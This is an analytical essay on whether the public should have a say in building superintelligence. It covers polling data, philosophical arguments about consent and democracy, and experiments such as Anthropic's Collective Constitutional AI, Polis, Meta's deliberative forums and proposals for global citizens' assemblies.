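The most important part of the statement may be that the ban is "not lifted" until there is agreement. American law lets a company build superintelligence unless Congress forbids it, so a deadlocked Congress in effect permits it. Under the ban, a deadlock would stop development, so much depends on what would count as agreement to lift it.

A poll would be the cheapest test of public agreement, but many respondents may never have thought about the question. In April 2025 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) asked Americans whether the people developing AI represented their interests, and 54 percent said they did not know enough to say. A threshold would also be hard to choose. If 60 percent approved in March and 48 percent in June, it would be unclear whether a company that had started training in April had to stop.

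A legislature can hear evidence, attach conditions and repeal a law that turns out badly, and voters can remove its members. These are good reasons to prefer a law to a poll, but the AI industry and its critics spent heavily on the 2026 elections, and the winners campaigned mainly on other subjects. A bill might pass Congress because the companies had persuaded 60 senators, even if the public did not agree.

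A referendum would put the question to voters separately from other issues. The US Constitution has no procedure for a national referendum, although many states and towns hold their own. The most encouraging precedent is Austria's 1978 vote on whether to start a newly finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. 50.5 percent voted against it, a margin of about 30,000 votes, and the plant never opened. This shows that a public can refuse a technology even after the money has been spent, but so narrow a result is hardly "strong" agreement or disagreement. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had also hinted that he would resign if he lost, so some Austrians were probably voting against him rather than the reactor.

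Agreement across countries fits the danger best, because superintelligence would affect everyone, but it is also the hardest to obtain. The seven most populous countries contain about half of humanity, so a world vote decided by population could pass with hardly any support elsewhere. A vote decided by country would give Barbados as much weight as India. Switzerland deals with a smaller version of this problem by requiring constitutional changes to win both a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. Even a double majority would not help where people cannot freely criticise their government's policy, as in China.

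A workable compromise would be for each country with a frontier developer to pass a law after its public has had a serious chance to study the question, perhaps through a citizens' assembly. Most of the world would still have no vote.

### What the polls measure

Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' own poll of 2,000 American adults found 64 percent agreement and 5 percent support for the status quo. A reader's comment under plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, quotes the fuller finding that the 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. This is good evidence that people support the safety condition, but much weaker evidence that they want a vote, which is a separate condition.

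Other pollsters have asked about the pace of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered a Fox News poll. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) described a survey for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom AI super PACs had fought over.

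| Sponsor and date | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When developers should build superhuman AI, if ever | 64% not until proven safe, or never; 5% for fast, unregulated development |
| Fox News, January 2026 | US voters | Pace of AI | 59% too fast, 33% about right, 6% too slow |
| Bores's organisation, September 2026 | 1,502 registered voters | Pace of AI | Half said too fast |
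| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | US adults | Pace of AI | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | What AI companies should do | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |

The Quinnipiac result is the most informative because it separates people who want to stop from people who want to slow down. Together they make up 77 percent, but only 30 percent chose to stop, less than half the share that agreed with the Future of Life Institute's wording. Quinnipiac also asked about "powerful AI systems" rather than superhuman ones. Still, a campaigner could truthfully report that most Americans want to wait for proof of safety, and an opponent that most do not want to stop.

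Small differences in the answer options matter in other polls too. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup (2026), with Bentley University, found that 39 percent think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025, but 52 percent said it does equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac's figures leave few respondents who could have given that middle answer. Gold reports that voters of both parties want the public, not "billionaires in Silicon Valley", to decide the future of AI. If the pollsters used those words, few people were likely to choose the billionaires.

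Most Americans do not trust the people who now make decisions about AI. In Quinnipiac's survey, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Only 36 percent of voters told Fox News they were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, down from 39 percent in 2023. People who distrust both might want to decide for themselves, or simply want everything to go more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half gave high importance to competing with China, Trump's main argument for speed.

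### Why few people vote on AI

In the survey for Bores's organisation, AI came last of 13 issues that voters said they cared about. This is consistent with most of them wanting AI to slow down, because people can favour a policy in a poll without caring enough about it to change how they vote.

Suppose 1,000 voters divide as in the AP-NORC poll, with 640 who think AI is moving too fast and 80 who think it is moving too slowly. If one in 40 of the first group would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who proposes a slowdown gains 16 votes. If one in four of the second group would do so, perhaps because they work in the industry or own its shares, the candidate loses 20. The candidate then loses four votes overall, even though eight times as many people favour the policy as oppose it. Mancur Olson described a similar imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), in which a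 small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake.

Voters also need a candidate or party to reward. According to Ortutay and Sanders, few Americans think either party has an advantage on AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that Democrats led on the issue by 42 percent to 29, but it counted people as seeing no difference between the parties only if they volunteered that answer. Sixteen percent had no opinion, the most for any of the seven issues in the survey. In the same poll, 71 percent preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails for AI. A voter with that preference can still choose a candidate who opposes stricter guardrails if health care matters more to them.

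The local votes on data centres in November 2026 were unusual in avoiding this problem, because residents could oppose a data centre without also choosing a party. They did so in 40 of 41 places. A separate vote on superintelligence might produce an equally clear result, though most people know more about what a data centre would do to their town than about what superintelligence would do to them.

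### What Amodei and Altman have said

In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast in November 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He offered this as a reason for regulation. Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, argued on the conservative site Townhall that it was fine that nobody had elected Amodei.

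Amodei returned to the subject on 25 November 2026, after Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought advanced AI might eventually take over decisions that humans now make. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to give up their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify sacrificing legitimacy or self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished between letting AI govern people, which he opposes, and letting it complete a whole task, such as designing a cancer drug.

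The journalist Garrison Lovely replied the same day that a democratic process would have to start with whether to build the technology. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) collects Amodei's statements on the public's role. In February Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day contribute to the constitution that sets out Claude's values, but he would not do it yet "because the legislative process is so slow". In September he told CBS that a group of elected governments might jointly oversee his company's technology, which would be "the work of years". Yet Amodei thinks the kind of AI that most needs such oversight could arrive as soon as 2027, so on his own timetable governments would get their say after the most important decision had been made.

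Altman, by contrast, told Politico in October that people should accept some bad things from AI, citing its benefits and their freedom to use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports that he would not give up those benefits for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, but that he made an exception for the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control. He also called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off" for a single lab to hold AI and share out the gains.

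Most societies already reason like this about cars, which kill over a million people a year. But legislatures set speed limits, and voters can change them, whereas Altman decides which bad things OpenAI will tolerate. Someone who loses their savings to an AI scam may never have used OpenAI's products.

### Consent to a grave risk

The simplest argument for the ban treats superintelligence as an experiment on everyone:

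1. It is wrong to expose people to a grave risk without their consent.
2. Building superintelligence would expose everyone to a grave risk.
3. Therefore it is wrong to build superintelligence without everyone's consent.

In the *60 Minutes* interview, Amodei himself called AI an experiment and described Anthropic as an attempt to put "bumpers or guardrails" on it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Even careful doctors normally need the consent of each person they experiment on. The second premise also has support among people who build AI. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would end in human extinction or something similarly bad, a level of risk that no ethics committee would approve for healthy volunteers in a drug trial.

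However, eight billion people will never all consent to anything. The first premise would also rule out ordinary activities such as driving, which puts pedestrians at some risk of death without their consent. Robert Nozick considered this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and suggested allowing some risky acts if those who benefit compensate the victims. Compensation does not work for a risk that could kill everyone, because there might be nobody left to receive it.

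The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives a better answer in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). He argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Pedestrians, for example, accept some danger from cars and get ambulances and food deliveries in return. Superintelligence could meet this test if its benefits were widely shared and people had a fair way of deciding how much risk to take. Neither is assured today. Hansson's test requires less than unanimous consent, and "strong public buy-in" is a reasonable attempt to define the level of consent needed.

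Some people could also reasonably want to take the risk. A woman with a fatal illness might accept a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in return for a 50 percent chance of a cure, while her healthy daughter might refuse. No procedure can satisfy both. Delay does not create a new danger for the mother, since her illness would have killed her anyway, but it could take away her chance of a cure.

### A say for everyone affected

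Robert Dahl, a political scientist who spent his career studying democracy, defended the all-affected principle as a rule for governments. Applied to a company, the argument runs:

1. People whose lives a decision would greatly affect should have a say in it.
2. A decision to build superintelligence would greatly affect nearly everyone's life.
3. Therefore nearly everyone should have a say in whether to build it.

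Nozick offered a counterexample to the first premise, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. If four men propose to a woman, her choice may affect all of them deeply, but they do not get to vote on whom she marries, because it is her life. A lab might likewise argue that it can decide how to use its own chips. The comparison fails where the harm is serious enough. The rejected suitors never had a right to marry her, but people do have a right not to be killed by a rogue AI. The first premise should therefore be limited to decisions that threaten what people already have a right to. If the danger from superintelligence is real, this narrower premise still covers everybody.

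A harder problem is that a majority could block a benefit others badly need. If 90 percent of people are healthy, they could vote to avoid a small risk to themselves and leave the sick 10 percent without treatments. John Stuart Mill warned in *On Liberty* (1859) that a majority can oppress people as thoroughly as a king. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have proposed giving people power in proportion to their stake in a decision. This would give patients more influence over medical research, but it would make less difference to a vote on superintelligence, because everyone's survival may be at stake.

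The signatories would answer that a ban on superintelligence still allows narrower AI to search for cures. Nobody knows how much faster superintelligence would find them, so it is unclear whether narrower AI is enough. A majority can also correct a mistaken ban more easily than a mistaken launch, because it can vote to lift the ban. But lifting it would not bring back patients who died in the meantime, and the case for waiting weakens with each year in which scientists learn nothing new about safety.

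### A check on concentrated power

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when somebody else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master is still a slave. This suggests a third argument:

1. Nobody should hold great power over other people unless those people can check it.
2. Whoever controls superintelligence would hold great power over everyone else.
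3. Therefore the public must be able to check whoever controls it.

The argument applies to Amodei even if he means well and is as careful as he says, and it would apply equally to a government that took over his company. Amodei shares this worry, and told CBS that one government could abuse the technology just as a company could. But the argument supports less than the statement demands, because courts, inspectors and elections can check power without a ban on the technology that creates it. A ban would also create a new power, since somebody would have to inspect data centres around the world to enforce it.

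The usual objection to a ban is that if Americans vote to stop and China continues, superintelligence may end up with the Communist Party, which the Chinese public cannot remove. That is a serious reason to want any ban to be international. But it bears on how people should vote, not on whether the decision should be theirs. A public that feared China enough could vote to race, which would give the labs the mandate they lack now.

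Amodei complains that legislatures are slow. A law that takes three years to pass may deal with models that nobody uses any more. The ban would avoid this problem, because nothing irreversible would happen while legislators argued. Legislatures can also move quickly by delegating, as when they let a central bank set interest rates without a vote each time. The labs partly choose the pace of AI themselves, so they are not in a good position to cite it as a reason for leaving the public out.

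### What the public knows

The last argument is about making better decisions:

1. Whether to build superintelligence depends partly on what people value and how it would change their lives.
2. People know these things about themselves better than engineers do.
3. Therefore a decision that leaves the public out ignores relevant knowledge.

In 1927, John Dewey compared the public to someone wearing a shoe that pinches, who knows where it hurts even though the shoemaker knows how to mend it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on his motorway day and night. He may know nothing about machine learning, but he has a better idea than most researchers of what his town would lose.

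The obvious objection is that ordinary citizens cannot judge whether a superintelligent model would obey its developers. Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that citizens have a right to competent decisions, and that most voters know too little to make them. Defenders of democracy often answer with a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If voters judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 55 percent of the time, a majority of 1,001 voters will be right about 99.9 percent of the time. But the majority will be wrong equally often if each voter is right only 45 percent of the time. There is no good reason to assume the higher figure on a technical question that almost nobody has studied, and people who see the same advertisements do not judge independently.

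The statement's two conditions deal with this objection rather well. Scientists would judge whether developers can build superintelligence safely, and the public would judge whether it wants the result. But "safe" might mean a 1 percent risk of catastrophe or one in a million, and choosing between them is not a scientific question. Researchers could also disagree for decades, which would give a stubborn minority of them more power than any voter. Even so, expertise better qualifies people to advise than to rule. David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being right does not by itself give someone authority over others.

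### Whether superintelligence is the right subject

Some critics of the AI companies reject the whole discussion of superintelligence. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the institute was dwelling on imaginary future disasters. They wanted people to pay attention to what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and flooding the internet with synthetic text and images.

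They argue partly that frightening predictions help the companies, because investors may be drawn to a product described as powerful enough to take over the world. Rules aimed at such dangers may also burden smaller competitors or developers of open-weight models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this accusation in November 2025, after Anthropic publicised a cyberattack that hackers had carried out with Claude. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," he told a senator who had expressed alarm, according to Rogelberg. Meta published open-weight models, so LeCun had an interest too. Even Amodei accuses his rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" for "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" while building much the same products, Castro reports.

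This criticism works well against warnings that commit the speaker to nothing, such as the 2023 sentence on extinction that the lab heads signed. It works less well against a ban, because if the 2025 statement became law, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to abandon the goal that justifies much of their investment.

Critics also argue that concern about superintelligence crowds out concern about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 in survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, the immediate harms worried them more than existential risk did. Similarly, in Quinnipiac's 2026 survey, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing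 so by themselves. Ortutay and Sanders report that almost the same share of Americans want the government to protect workers as want it to keep AI under human control.

Survey respondents can worry about several harms at once, but legislators have limited time, so concern about catastrophic risks could still crowd out other concerns in Congress or the state capitols. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois address catastrophic risks and do not help an illustrator whose work a company used without asking. But a legislature can pass more than one law, and the same few companies are responsible for both kinds of harm. Lovely combines the two complaints. He objects to superintelligence mainly because its developers want to replace human labour, and he doubts that any country's public would vote for that.

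## Experiments in giving the public a say over AI

Since 2022, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have asked thousands of people how AI should behave, and several governments have invited comments on their AI policies. In nearly every case, the company or government was free to ignore the answers. Two prominent advocates of public deliberation now want a global citizens' assembly to decide how fast frontier AI is developed.

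### What "democratising AI" can mean

AI companies often promise to democratise AI, usually meaning that more people will be able to use it. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, in *Democratising AI*, separate four meanings:

- **Use:** more people can afford AI tools and work them without training.
- **Development:** more people can build or modify models. Over 1,000 volunteers, for example, helped build BLOOM, an open language model that works in 46 languages.
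- **Profits:** the money reaches people outside the industry, through taxes or a promise such as the "Windfall Clause". A company that adopted this clause would have to give away part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a large share of the world's economic output, such as 1 percent.
- **Governance:** the people whom AI affects have influence over how companies develop, use and share it.

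A company can have a billion users and still make every decision itself. Wider access can also conflict with public control. An AI tool that discovers drugs can also design poisons, and few people outside pharmaceutical research need the tool, so the public might well vote to restrict it. Seger and colleagues put governance first because wide access is desirable only if the people affected want it. Access is also hard to take back. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within a week somebody had leaked them publicly.

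### How much power a process transfers

In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2025), Ovadya, Redman and colleagues grade public participation by how much power it takes away from whoever would otherwise decide alone. They borrowed the idea for their six Democracy Levels from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The table applies the Democracy Levels to a company's rules on how its AI may persuade people.

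| Level | How the company makes the rules |
|---|---|
| 0 | It writes them alone |
| 1 | It asks the public for recommendations and interprets them as it likes |
| 2 | A public process writes the rules, and the company can change or veto them only by a procedure it fixed in advance |
| 3 | A public process writes the rules, and the company must adopt them if they are feasible |
| 4 | A binding process also starts automatically in set circumstances, such as before each new model |
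| 5 | Public bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

A higher level is not always better, because a binding process that is easy to manipulate could do more harm than one the company ignores. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of appointed experts, can overrule the company on individual posts, which puts it at level 4, but it isn't meant to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also ask whether the participants are representative and well informed, whether the company can legally bind itself to the result, and whether the public knows about the process and trusts it.

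On this scale, some towns have given the public more say over data centres than any lab has given it over a model. Grove City, Ohio, for example, must get voter approval for large developments, which is roughly level 4.

### What the companies tried

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, which asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. The sample roughly matched the adult population in age, sex, income and region, but the organisers screened out people unfamiliar with AI. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic merged duplicates, rewrote the most widely supported statements as principles and trained a small research model on them. It trained a second model on the company's own constitution for comparison.

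About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model. One pair of small models is weak evidence for that, but the result makes it harder to argue that public input must make a model worse.

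The experiment had very little effect on the models Anthropic sold. The company used one of the public's principles, about being accessible to people with disabilities, to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues place the exercise "arguably" at level 1. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would edit, accept or reject what people wrote.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to build prototypes for collecting public views on AI. The total of $1 million is less than a fifth of what France spent on one citizens' assembly about climate change. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could do.

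In 2025, OpenAI consulted the public on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people in several countries judged possible answers to sensitive questions, and OpenAI compared their judgments with the document. It changed the Model Spec in some, but not all, of the places where the two differed. The consultation probably affected more users than Anthropic's experiment, because the Model Spec covers models on sale, but OpenAI's staff still chose which changes to accept.

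Meta's community forums gave people more chance to think. Meta ran them with Stanford University, using a method called deliberative polling. Organisers survey a representative sample, give people balanced briefing papers, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The first forum, in 2022, brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Two more, in 2023 and 2024, each asked over 1,000 people about generative AI, including whether chatbots should remember what users had told them. Meta treated the results as advice, so outsiders cannot easily tell which products, if any, the forums changed. Neither Meta nor Anthropic announced a budget for its exercise.

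More recently, Anthropic has consulted its customers instead of a cross-section of the public. Over one week in 2025, it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. The interviews left out everyone who avoids Claude or cannot get it, and Anthropic did not ask participants to decide anything. A small internal team wrote the new constitution that the company published in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and from Claude itself. On the Democracy Levels scale, this is a step back from 2023.

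*Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, published by the research organisation DemocracyNext, sets out three objections to such exercises from its founder, Claudia Chwalisz: the labs set the agenda, the results do not bind them, and the methods fall short of established standards, for example by excluding people who know little about AI. She asks whether a lab that commissions a consultation about itself is accepting oversight or only looking for legitimacy. Outsiders can't know a company's motives, but they could ask it to promise in advance to answer every recommendation publicly and give reasons for each one it rejects. Making that promise would take little effort, so a refusal would make her suspicion more convincing.

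### Finding agreement with Polis

For its 2023 experiment, Anthropic used Polis, free software for finding opinions shared by people who otherwise disagree. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They cannot reply to each other, so they have little to gain from being rude. The software groups together people who tend to vote alike.

For each statement, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree. It adds one to the number who agreed and two to the number who voted, then divides the first total by the second. If 80 of the 98 people who voted in a group agreed, the estimate is 81/100, or 0.81. The adjustment matters most when there are few votes. If only two people in a group have voted and both agreed, the estimate is 3/4 instead of 1. Polis then multiplies the estimates for all the groups to get the statement's group-aware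 consensus.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Statement B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

B ranks higher, although A may well have more supporters. If Group 1 has 700 members and Group 2 has 300, about 693 people agree with A (567 plus 126) and only 600 with B. A has more supporters whenever Group 1 contains more than about 46 percent of the participants. A simple majority vote would then choose A, leaving Group 2 with a principle that most of its members do not support.

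Multiplying the groups' levels of support favors statements that no group dislikes much. A statement with 95 percent support in one group and 10 percent in the other scores below 0.1, so a large group cannot win just by outnumbering a small one. This is a sensible way to write rules for a chatbot that everybody will use. It also gives people a reason to word their proposals so that opponents can accept them.

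But the score does not measure the size of each group or how strongly people feel. Two fifths of each group did not support statement B, and some of them may be the people it would hurt most. A minority too small or scattered to form its own group gets no protection. Bland statements, such as that an AI should be honest, also score well because almost nobody votes against them. In Anthropic's experiment, participants split over whether an AI should prioritize the common good or individual liberty, so neither version entered the public constitution. The model still had to answer questions where the two conflict, and the consultation gave Anthropic no guidance on how it should do so.

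### When governments ask

Governments usually consult the public by publishing a document and waiting for comments. Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University and a colleague compared how the United States, Colombia and Australia did this for AI. In each country, less than 1 percent of the population took part. Officials made little effort to reach people who would not normally reply, and rarely showed how the comments had affected policy.

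In 2023 the US Commerce Department received about 1,400 comments on how to hold AI developers accountable, and an Australian consultation on safe and responsible AI received about 500. The respondents chose themselves, and people with a professional interest or a grievance are much more likely to find such a notice and answer it. This is a bigger problem than the low turnout, since a well-chosen sample of 1,000 people can represent a whole country.

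A large response does not guarantee influence either. More than 10,000 people and organisations commented in early 2025 on what President Trump's AI Action Plan should contain. Many were artists and writers who objected to companies training models on their work without permission. The plan, published in July, did not mention copyright. Australia's government initially did more of what its respondents wanted, proposing ten compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024, but the next year it dropped the idea of a separate law and relied mainly on existing ones. Colombia invited comments on a draft national AI policy in 2024 and approved the final version in February 2025. None of these governments had to follow the comments they received.

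Taiwan shows that an advisory process can work much better. In 2024 its government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what to do about fraudulent advertisements that used AI-generated images of famous people. A lottery chose 447 people from thousands of volunteers to form a group that matched the population, and they met online in 44 small groups. About 85 percent supported a package of measures that included making platforms liable for victims' losses. The legislature passed a law that year with support from several parties. The legislature could have refused, but the question was narrow, most people hated the advertisements, and officials had asked because they wanted to act.

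### A global assembly to set the pace

Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister during most of that work, now wants a citizens' assembly to help decide how fast frontier AI advances. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, which Tang wrote with Landemore (2026), proposes an assembly that represents "humanity's diversity" and is independent of both frontier labs and national governments. Landemore and Tang think labs and countries would slow down if each trusted the others to do the same. They also think a rival government has little reason to believe evaluators whom the labs invite and whose thresholds the labs write, so they want a witness that every side can trust.

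The Global Assembly on climate change in 2021 chose its members by a worldwide lottery. Organisers first picked 100 places at random, with more in crowded regions. Local groups recruited candidates in each place, and a second lottery chose 100 members who roughly matched the world's population. An AI assembly with 1,000 seats filled in the same way would have about 175 members from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. Barbados would get a member about once in 30 assemblies. This method is fair to individuals, but Americans may not accept limits on their own companies from a body in which they hold 4 percent of the seats. China's government could also prevent its citizens from joining, or punish them for what they said.

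An assembly's independence depends partly on who pays for its interpreters, travel and staff, and who chooses the experts its members hear. Landemore's two proposals of 2026 differ on this point. Her earlier essay asks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to start a global consultation on their own platforms, because nobody else can reach a billion people quickly. Slower online discussions would follow, then national assemblies and finally a global assembly convened by the United Nations. Landemore admits that the AI systems summarising people's answers would not be neutral. She cites an investigation by The Economist of 25 frontier models, which found that their values were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of the 88 countries it compared them with. To remain independent, an assembly that began with such a summary would have to be free to discard it.

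*Mandate.* A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, argues that citizens can say what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and can later judge whether institutions acted properly. It argues that they should not diagnose technical failures, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. For emergencies, it suggests that an assembly set limits in advance on what officials may do. If the same approach were used to set the pace of AI development, citizens could decide what chance of catastrophe is acceptable, and evaluators could judge whether a model exceeds it. An assembly would be too slow to approve each new model, since France's climate assembly took nine months.

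The proposal is weakest on enforcement. Landemore and Tang argue that the labs need assurance more than coercion, but that argument fails if one lab expects to gain a permanent lead by racing alone. In her earlier essay, Landemore compares a global AI constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for violating. She suggests that countries which refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals for chips. That might persuade a country that buys its chips abroad, but it would not work on the United States, whose companies design most of them.

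Other campaigners ask for less. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) set out five designs. In the simplest, regional citizens' panels would comment on scientific reports and send delegates to AI summits. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to add citizen deliberation to international AI governance, published recommendations for the UN's next dialogue on AI in July 2026. Governments could adopt these ideas without giving up any power, which makes them easier to achieve but leaves them at level 1.

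### What earlier assemblies achieved

Ireland has the best record. In 2013 a convention of 66 randomly chosen citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended legalising same-sex marriage, and 62 percent of voters approved it in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended allowing abortion, and 66 percent of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban in 2018. Politicians had avoided both subjects for years. In *Democracy without division*, a mostly sceptical review of Landemore's latest book, Rentoul (2026) accepts that the assemblies helped them overcome that inertia.

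Irish voters have also rejected ideas that came from assemblies. The 2013 convention proposed letting younger people run for president, and 73 percent of voters rejected the idea. In 2024, voters defeated two amendments on family and care by at least about two to one, although the government had changed the wording an assembly had recommended. A few dozen people who have spent months studying a question may reach views that most of the public does not share. This is partly the purpose of an assembly, but it means its members cannot simply consent on everyone else's behalf.

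President Emmanuel Macron made a stronger promise to France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, saying he would pass its proposals on "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. The 150 members produced 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three almost at once, and parliament weakened many of the others. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a blog post in favour of assemblies, puts the share implemented at more than 60 percent, but the members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. Rentoul regards the convention as Macron's failed attempt to get round the "yellow vest" protesters, who had forced him to abandon a rise in fuel tax.

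The assembly with the firmest commitment behind it narrowly failed. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked 160 citizens to choose a voting system and agreed in advance to hold a referendum on their choice. Their proposal won 58 percent of the vote in 2005, but the government had required 60 percent.

A global AI assembly would have no world electorate to ratify a speed limit on AI and no world government to impose it. The Irish assemblies were effective because the constitution required a referendum, so voters gave the final decision its authority and the government had to carry it out. The 2021 Global Assembly is a closer precedent. Its members presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow, but no government had promised to act on it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race*, a permanent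 version began in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, none of which has a frontier lab.

Some scholars doubt that assemblies deserve so much attention. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too heavily on random selection and deliberation, and should instead study lasting publics and how they shape what people do together. An assembly disbands when it finishes, while the groups that oppose data centres remain and can campaign against a council that breaks its word. Macron might have found the French assembly's proposals harder to weaken if its members had belonged to a union or a party with millions of voters.

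### Whether being consulted is enough

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes a more basic objection in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024). He argues that AI systems increasingly exercise authority over people, and that two problems undermine their claim to it: people cannot see how the systems reach their decisions, and the principles behind those decisions do not come from a political community that the people belong to. Publishing a constitution helps with the first problem but not the second, because the company still sets the rules, even if it asks the public for suggestions.

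Abiri wants citizens to write the constitution and developers to be legally required to use it. He also wants court-like public bodies to apply its principles to particular cases, building up precedent. This would answer the complaint about authority within one country. It would be much harder to apply to a model that people use in 150 countries, since an American constitution for Claude would be no more legitimate in Nigeria than Anthropic's own.

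Landemore replies to this kind of objection that every constitution now accepted as legitimate began with serious exclusions. Men wrote most of the early ones without women, and later generations corrected them instead of starting again. The analogy is weaker than she thinks, because those constitutions created legislatures and rules for amendment, which excluded people could eventually use to demand a share of power. A company's consultation creates no such institutions or rules, and the company can decline to hold another.

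Still, imperfect public input is better than none when the alternative is a constitution written only by a few employees. The people Anthropic consulted in 2023 suggested a principle about disability that the company thought worth adding. This made Claude slightly better but gave Anthropic no more right to decide its values. Legislators may also treat a well-publicised consultation as a reason not to act. Ovadya and colleagues respond that governments are too slow to do everything and may themselves be undemocratic, so it makes sense to try new methods inside companies first.

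A company could give the public real authority without waiting for a treaty. Democracy Without Borders describes an earlier proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas for a citizens' assembly, with members from around the world, to join or replace OpenAI's appointed board. Anthropic could use its existing trust, which can elect a majority of the company's directors. If a randomly chosen assembly picked the trustees, people with no stake in the company could help remove directors who released a dangerous model. Employees could still walk out, as OpenAI's threatened to in 2023, but they would have to defy an assembly of ordinary people from around the world rather than four directors.
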